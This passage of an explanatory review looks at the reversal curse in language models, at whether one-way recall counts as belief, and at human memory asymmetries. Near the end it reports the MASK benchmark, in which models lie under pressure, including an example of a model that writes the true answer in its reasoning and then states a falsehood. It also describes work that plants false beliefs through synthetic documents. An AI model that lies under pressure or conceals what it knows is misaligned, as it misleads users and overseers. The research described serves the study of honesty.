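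Surnames account for many of the correct choices, since matching surnames alone did better than the uncorrected reverse score on the selected parents. But the forward method's lead was even larger when parent and child had different surnames, at 71.4% to 44.2% with the full correction.

The correction relies on an estimate of how likely each name is, and a poor estimate could explain some of the gap. Seo and Lim tried several versions and tuned their strength, but even the best version, chosen using the right answers for the selected parents, reached only 81.8%. This is good evidence that the models use different stored information for the two sentences. When the models had to write the child's name themselves, none got more than 2.4% right, so they could often identify children they could not name.

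### How common names distort the ranking

The reverse score partly measures how common a name is. The singer Paulina Rubio is the daughter of the Mexican actress Susana Dosamantes, and the forward score correctly ranked Rubio first. The reverse score selected the actor Diego Luna, whose name is more probable on its own. Subtracting each name's own probability changed the choice to Odiseo Bichir, whose name is less probable than Rubio's.

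The same thing happened across the selected parents. Here they are in three groups, according to how probable the right child's name is on its own:

| Probability of the right name | Forward | Reverse, no correction | Reverse, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 95.1% | 61.7% | 89.8% |
| Middle third | 92.2% | 78.1% | 85.7% |
| Highest third | 93.5% | 82.4% | 57.5% |

Without a correction, 315 of the 349 errors were names more probable than the right one. The full correction helped children with rare names but penalized those with common names too heavily. The forward score avoids the problem because it always scores the parent's name.

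"Forward" here means from child to parent, because the families came from a search for children with English Wikipedia articles. Seo and Lim then collected 1,024 families in which only the parent had an article, and the better direction switched to parent to child. With random wrong names, accuracy at identifying the right child was 85.1% using the sentence that starts with the parent and 81.4% using the one that starts with the child. For identifying the parent of a given child, the accuracies were 88.2% and 80.0%.

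The models therefore did better when the sentence began with the better-known person, whichever person the question asked for. Seo and Lim suggest that texts about notable people more often make them the subject of the sentence. This fits the reversal curse, but the two sets of families also differ in names and historical periods. Nobody counted the word orders in the training text, although the text used for OLMo 2, one of the four models, is public.

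Seo and Lim also trained small diffusion models on the selected children. These models answered 78.0% of reverse questions with the forward labels and 63.3% with the fully corrected reverse labels. Models trained without reverse answers stayed below 3%, including a diffusion model trained with any-order masking and a left-to-right model trained with sentences based on Ma and colleagues' identity bridge. Neither remedy can therefore be relied on for real families.

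### Finding out why a check failed

A failed reversal has several possible causes, and a tester can separate them with a few more questions:

| Possible cause | What to try | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reverse question has several answers | Look up all the correct answers | The unexpected name is one of them |
| The model favors a common name | Ask the same question about unrelated people | The same name keeps coming up |
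| The model can't get to the fact from this end | Ask for the fact from the other end, then show the model both names | It answers correctly and accepts the full statement |
| The model contradicts itself | Ask how likely the fact is, in both wordings | One probability is high, the other low |

A tester first needs to check how many correct answers the reversed question has, because testing the model can't fix a bad question. If a mother has three children and the model names one at random, it will name the child in the original question only a third of the time. A tester can accept any of the children or add details that leave only one, as in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) uses the surrounding text to narrow the possibilities.

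A single inconsistency may be noise. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to see whether inconsistencies persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, but GLM's discrepancies mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist, so asking again would not remove them.

A model that names Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother but says "I don't know" when asked for Pfeiffer's son has failed to use the fact, but it has not contradicted itself. A wrong name is an error but not necessarily a contradiction, because a woman can have two sons. When a relation allows only one answer, a wrong answer can contradict an earlier one. For example, a model that calls Paris the capital of France and then says that the capital of France is Lyon has made two claims that can't both be true. If it gives a different city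 each time it is asked, it is probably guessing, but giving Lyon every time would be a more serious conflict.

The clearest contradiction is when the model assigns different probabilities to two wordings of the same fact. Suppose it gives "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" a probability of 98% and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" 2%. Someone could buy a bet with a one-dollar payout from the model for 2 cents using the second wording, then sell it back for 98 cents using the first, and profit whether or not the fact is true. Both statements contain both names, so a failure to recall a name would not explain the difference. If the model gives both statements about 98%, its probabilities are consistent, even if it can't produce Cruise's name when asked who Pfeiffer's son is.

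A model can pass a reversal check without inferring one direction from the other. It may have memorized the fact in both orders or guessed the right person from a shared surname. To rule out these explanations, a tester can teach the model an invented fact in one order or edit a known fact in one direction. A model that infers the reverse answer from the forward fact should change both answers after an edit, but Llama 2 almost never did in tests by Ma, Gu and colleagues.

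## Whether a model that fails in one direction holds a belief

A model that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son has not contradicted itself. One can still doubt that it believes she is his mother. The argument against belief goes like this:

1. Believing that A is B includes being ready to use this fact when someone asks about B.
2. The model is not ready to use it when someone asks about B.
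3. So the model does not believe that A is B.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but that depends on what counts as using a fact.

The first premise is too strong even for people if using a fact means recalling it unaided. Someone who can't recall a neighbor's name at a party still believes the neighbor has that name, because she would recognize it and will probably remember it later. It is harder to say that someone believes Pfeiffer's son is Cruise if she can always name Cruise's mother but never has any idea who Pfeiffer's son is, however long she thinks. GPT-3 was more like the person in this second case after Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned it, since in the reverse direction it gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

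The second premise is true of GPT-3 if using the fact means recalling the name. But "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer the mother of Tom Cruise?" is also a question about Pfeiffer, and it contains both names. After name-first training, Lin and colleagues' chat models could almost never recall the right name, but they usually picked it from four options, perhaps by retrieving what they had learned about each name in turn. Whether they did so matters for determining what the models have stored, but a person who answered this way would still be using what she believed.

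The argument therefore fails for many models. If "use" means unaided recall, the first premise is too strict, and if it means any use at all, the second premise is often false. The argument is much stronger for a model that can't recall the name, can't recognize it and doesn't accept the full statement in either wording.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. A person who believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother will tend to say so when asked, conclude that Cruise's children are her grandchildren, and be surprised to read that she never had a son. Some people have only some of these tendencies. Schwitzgebel calls these cases "in-between" and holds that it is not quite right to say either that such people have the belief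 or that they lack it.

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) criticizes this account but describes one of its best examples. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He complains to his wife and starts planning another route, but then sets off toward the bridge as usual. The information guides some of Ben's behavior and not the rest, and asking whether he "really" believes that the bridge is closed seems to miss what is interesting about this.

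A one-way fact fits this description well. The model answers the forward question, completes passages about the pair and may accept the full statement, but it can't produce the source from the target. How far the model falls short of belief depends on how many of the other tendencies it has. If models have no feelings, they lack the emotional part of the cluster for every fact, not just one-way facts.

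Schwitzgebel's account also implies that storing a fact is not enough for believing it. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université summarize his example of a student who learns which passage of the *Mengzi* contains a certain debate, then gradually forgets it over decades. If he sincerely says he doesn't know and usually can't recall it, it is implausible that he still believes it just because some trace remains in his brain. By this standard, a model that can complete a Wikipedia passage stating a fact, but can't answer questions about that fact in either direction, has stored it without believing it.

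Calling the case "in-between" gives a researcher a next step, which is to list what the model can and can't do with the fact. Critics could object that the label avoids the question, but further argument about the word "belief" would add nothing to that list.

### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask instead whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks to determine what it writes. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. A language model has no use for money, but researchers can inspect all of its internal activations. They look for the marks with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read them from the activations.

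They propose four standards, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires | What it means for Pfeiffer and Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on facts the model should have learned | One fact makes hardly any difference |
| Coherence | Sentences with the same meaning get the same mark, and negations get the opposite one | "Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother" and "Cruise is Pfeiffer's son" both count as true |
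| Uniformity | The same method of reading the marks works across subjects | The method should work for both wordings |
| Use | The marks influence what the model writes | Changing the mark to "false" should make the model deny the relationship |

Coherence is the standard most relevant to reversal. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which should both be marked true or both false. But the probe is applied to complete sentences that contain both names, while the reversal curse is a failure to supply a missing name. A model could mark both wordings as true and still be unable to name Pfeiffer's son.

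This could easily happen in a left-to-right model. By the end of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise", the model has read his name and can use the forward link from him to her to check the claim. Llama 2 may have done the same after Ma, Gu and colleagues edited it, when it accepted many of the new facts in reversed yes-or-no questions but failed nearly all the open-ended ones.

A failed coherence test would not be conclusive either, because the probe may be faulty. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negations. The probe had apparently learned to detect something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

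Coda-Forno and colleagues tentatively found that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. On this account, that finding does not rule out belief, because a model reading a sentence could use either entry to classify it as true or false. To test this, one could train a model on invented facts in one order and apply a probe to both wordings. If the probe marked only the trained wording as true, that would be much stronger evidence against belief than failed recall is.

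### Do coherence norms apply to a language model?

One could also object that language models have no beliefs that could be coherent or incoherent. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) accept this for some models but not for others. They distinguish being irrational, or violating norms of reason, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from being arational, like a toaster, to which those norms don't apply.

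Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states that are supposed to match the text, whether or not the text is true. Even an accurate picture of the world inside such a model would only be a means of predicting words, so they conclude that it is not a belief. They also see no reason to demand consistency from a model trained on inconsistent text. Fine-tuning can change this if human raters reward truthful answers. The model's states are then also supposed to be true, and coherence norms apply to the model much as they apply to people.

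(Herrmann and Levinstein reject the first step. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, they point out, and humans still came to track the truth because it helped.)

On this view, a purely pretrained model does not believe that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, but this has nothing to do with the reversal curse, because it would have no beliefs even if it answered in both directions. For models fine-tuned to be truthful, Hofweber and colleagues define the strength of a belief through the question "Is it the case that *p*?". If *a* is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing and *d* that of all the ways of disagreeing, then

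$$\text{credence}(p)=\frac{a}{a+d}.$$

If a model assigns 60% probability to agreeing replies, 20% to disagreeing replies and 20% to evasive ones, its credence is 0.75, ignoring the evasive replies. This measure doesn't test recall, because the question contains both names.

The definition has a gap when it comes to reversal. It assigns a credence to a proposition, but the model receives a sentence, and two sentences that express the same proposition may get different credences, such as the 0.98 and 0.02 in the earlier betting example. Hofweber and colleagues use a standard measure of error, the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The model's error is 0.02² + 0.98², or about 0.96, whether the claim is true or false. A credence of 0.5 in both wordings gives an error of 0.5 either way. So a model that aims at truth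 would do better to make the two credences agree, even without knowing which one is right.

Hofweber and colleagues warn that a model may be incoherent simply because it learned from incoherent text. This explanation doesn't fit the reversal curse, because text doesn't contradict itself by always naming the celebrity first. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, for example, were consistent. One could train a model on them, fine-tune it for truthfulness and compare its credences in the same fact stated in each order.

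A one-way edit is a more serious problem than a one-way fact because it can make a model inconsistent, not just unable to answer. If a developer edits a model to output that Paris is the capital of England, and it still answers London when asked for England's capital, its answers are incompatible. Hofweber and colleagues don't regard an edit as reasoning by the model, but they hold that the resulting beliefs must still be coherent.

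### Comparing people

Psychologists have studied for over a century whether people show a similar asymmetry. In a typical experiment, volunteers study randomly paired words, then see one word from each pair and try to recall the other. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002) reviews this research and finds that people usually do about equally well in both directions. In Bennet Murdock's experiments in the 1960s, scores in the two directions were nearly identical whether people had seen a pair once or three times, and whether the test came early or late.

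Two separate links, one in each direction, could also produce equal averages if they were equally strong on average. Kahana therefore tested each pair twice and measured whether success in one direction predicted success in the other. The correlation was close to 1, about as high as between two tests in the same direction. Aenugu and Huber caution that some people have better memories and some pairs are easier, which can make recall look symmetric when it isn't.

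The same comparison for GPT-5, worked out from its WikiProfile results, gives a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the coefficient. The material differs too much to compare the exact numbers, but GPT-5's success in one direction is a much weaker predictor of its success in the other.

One of the memory models in Kahana's paper shows how recall can work in only one direction. Each word is a vector, and studying the pairs (**a**₁, **b**₁), (**a**₂, **b**₂) and so on produces the matrix

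$$W=\sum_j \mathbf{b}_j\mathbf{a}_j^{\top}.$$

If the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, multiplying *W* by **a**₁ gives exactly **b**₁, but multiplying it by **b**₁ gives zero. Geva and colleagues describe the same kind of one-way lookup in feed-forward layers. Backward recall requires a second set of terms with the two words swapped. The data on word pairs suggest that human memory either adds both sets of terms with matching strengths or stores each pair as a unit.

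Human recall is not always symmetric, however. When people recall a list of words in any order they like, they are about twice as likely to go from a word to the one after it on the list as to the one before it. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) also found a forward advantage for lists in a fixed order, and even for groups of three words. Most people who know a poem would struggle to recall the line before a given one, as GPT-4 did with *Pride and Prejudice*, but we would still say they have beliefs about the order of the lines.

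The closest human parallel to left-to-right training is a way of learning word pairs in which people see the first word and have to produce the second before it appears. Practice makes the second word easier to recall, and forward recall becomes better than backward recall. In a 1970 experiment by Nancy Waugh, people got faster over the first five or six rounds of forward practice, then slowed almost to their original speed when she reversed the test. But they had learned the pairs thoroughly and could still answer, while fine-tuned models mostly can't answer in reverse.

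Kahana's near-perfect symmetry may not extend to facts like those in WikiProfile. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* tested 30 related and 30 unrelated word pairs in two experiments, and found that people could strengthen the two directions separately for the related pairs. A mother and her son are also a meaningful pair, so people's knowledge of families may be less symmetric than the classic results with random words suggest.

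The comparison supports only the conclusion that poor backward recall is compatible with having beliefs. It can't show that language models have any. Remembering that "table" went with "river" is not a belief about tables or rivers. The volunteers could also see both words at once and rehearse them in either order, whereas a left-to-right model processes the first name without access to the second. The volunteers learned their pairs minutes before the test, which is closer to reading a fact in a prompt than to learning it in training, and models reverse short statements well when they appear in the prompt.

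People also fail to connect two names for one thing. A reader may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and that Samuel Clemens grew up in Missouri without realizing that they are the same man. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have used such cases to argue that what someone believes depends on how they think of a person or thing. This weakens the first premise of the argument against belief, since a question about Clemens may fail to reveal what the reader believes about Twain. But the reader doesn't know that Twain is Clemens, and once she learns it she can usually get from either name to the other. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has been given the fact that connects the name to the description, but it still can't name Barrington when asked who directed the film.

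### How deeply a model can believe an implanted fact

Asking about a claim in both directions is only one way to test whether a model has learned more than a memorized sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat implanted claims like things they learned in pretraining, by checking whether a model applies the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally like a true statement.

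They wrote 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Nine were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and five were technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned recent events, half of them before and half after the end of the model's training data. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, using three methods:

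- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Editing.** They split each claim into single-sentence facts and applied AlphaEdit, a method based on MEMIT.
- **Synthetic documents.** A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that assumed the claim was true, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

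One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, give advice on safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, and had Claude argue against the claim for four rounds.

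Prompting and training on synthetic documents led the model to apply most claims in related tasks, while editing mostly did not. When challenged, models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the blatantly false claims. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues let a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position in at most 10% of cases.

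For the internal test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe can also detect quirks in the synthetic documents, so identifying a claim as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

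Some of the models were in-between cases of the kind Schwitzgebel describes. The model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Both tasks involve the same claim in the same direction, so models can hold a claim in some settings and not others even without the reversal curse.

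The main tests vary how indirect or hostile a question is, but none reverses the question. Many of the claims have no natural reverse question, and 40,000 varied documents probably state a fact in several orders anyway. But a reversal test would suit some claims, such as the claim that New Zealand has a third main island, Middle Island, whose capital is Meridian. Researchers could write documents that always mention the island before its capital, then ask which island has Meridian as its capital. If the model defended the claim through four rounds of debate but couldn't answer this question, it would have a firmly held belief that it could use in only one direction.

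There is indirect evidence that a model can easily reverse a claim it does not hold firmly. Models easily reverse a short statement in their prompt, but Slocum and colleagues found that they also give up prompted claims easily. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training a model on documents that agree with whatever facts are in its prompt. Its answers became firmer than with prompting alone, but it still abandoned the claims when someone pushed back over several turns. Models trained directly on 10,000 documents about one claim were more resistant to pushback. Measuring belief by ease of reversal would rank the prompted claims as the stronger beliefs, which seems wrong.

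### When a tester says that a model believes one thing and said another

The question matters in practice for tests of honesty, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to state a falsehood. They also asked about the same claim three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. Consistent answers counted as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicted this belief counted as a lie. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded "no belief" instead of a lie.

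Among the models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true, it agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that many of the false statements were not simple mistakes.

MASK defines belief more narrowly than Schwitzgebel does, because it relies on a model's statements when nothing is at stake. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they thought otherwise. He considers them in-between cases, since their sincere judgment doesn't settle what they believe. MASK's narrower definition is still reasonable for detecting lies, because the question there is whether pressure changed the model's statements.

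A test for lying can mislead if its neutral question runs in the opposite direction from the question asked under pressure. Suppose a journalist asks a model playing a publicist who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and the model gives a false name. If the tester's neutral question was "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and the model answered it correctly, the false name will look like a lie. But the model may be unable to name Pfeiffer's son under any circumstances, so the tester also needs to ask for her son's name without pressure. Most of MASK's claims are less prone to this problem because they are either yes-or-no statements or numbers, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

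Adding reverse questions to the consistency check would create the opposite error. A model that knows who Cruise's mother is but lies about it would fail the reverse question and be judged to have no belief. The neutral question should therefore ask for the same information as the question asked under pressure.

A model should also get the same thinking time on the neutral and pressured versions of a question. Thinking helps most on reverse questions, so a model might answer the neutral version correctly after thinking and then get the pressured one wrong because it had to reply at once. It also matters whether the system prompt supplies the relevant fact, as it does in some MASK situations. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these situations have no belief questions for that reason. Models don't always accept what a prompt tells them, so a false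 answer there shows that the model contradicted its instructions or information, but not necessarily a belief.

What a tester can reasonably claim depends on how closely the neutral question matches the one under pressure:

| Evidence | Reasonable claim |
|---|---|
| The model gives the right answer only when asked from the other end | It has learned the fact, but the false answer may be a failure of recall |
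| It repeatedly gives the right answer to the same question without pressure, with the same context and thinking time | The pressure changed its answer |
| It also writes the right answer in its reasoning before giving the false one | It had the right answer available and said something else |

The last result comes closest to what people usually mean by "it believes X but said Y". The claim should still include the conditions: "When asked without pressure to name Pfeiffer's son, and given the same time to think, the model named Tom Cruise in all eight attempts. When playing a publicist, it wrote his name in its reasoning and then told the journalist that Pfeiffer had no children."
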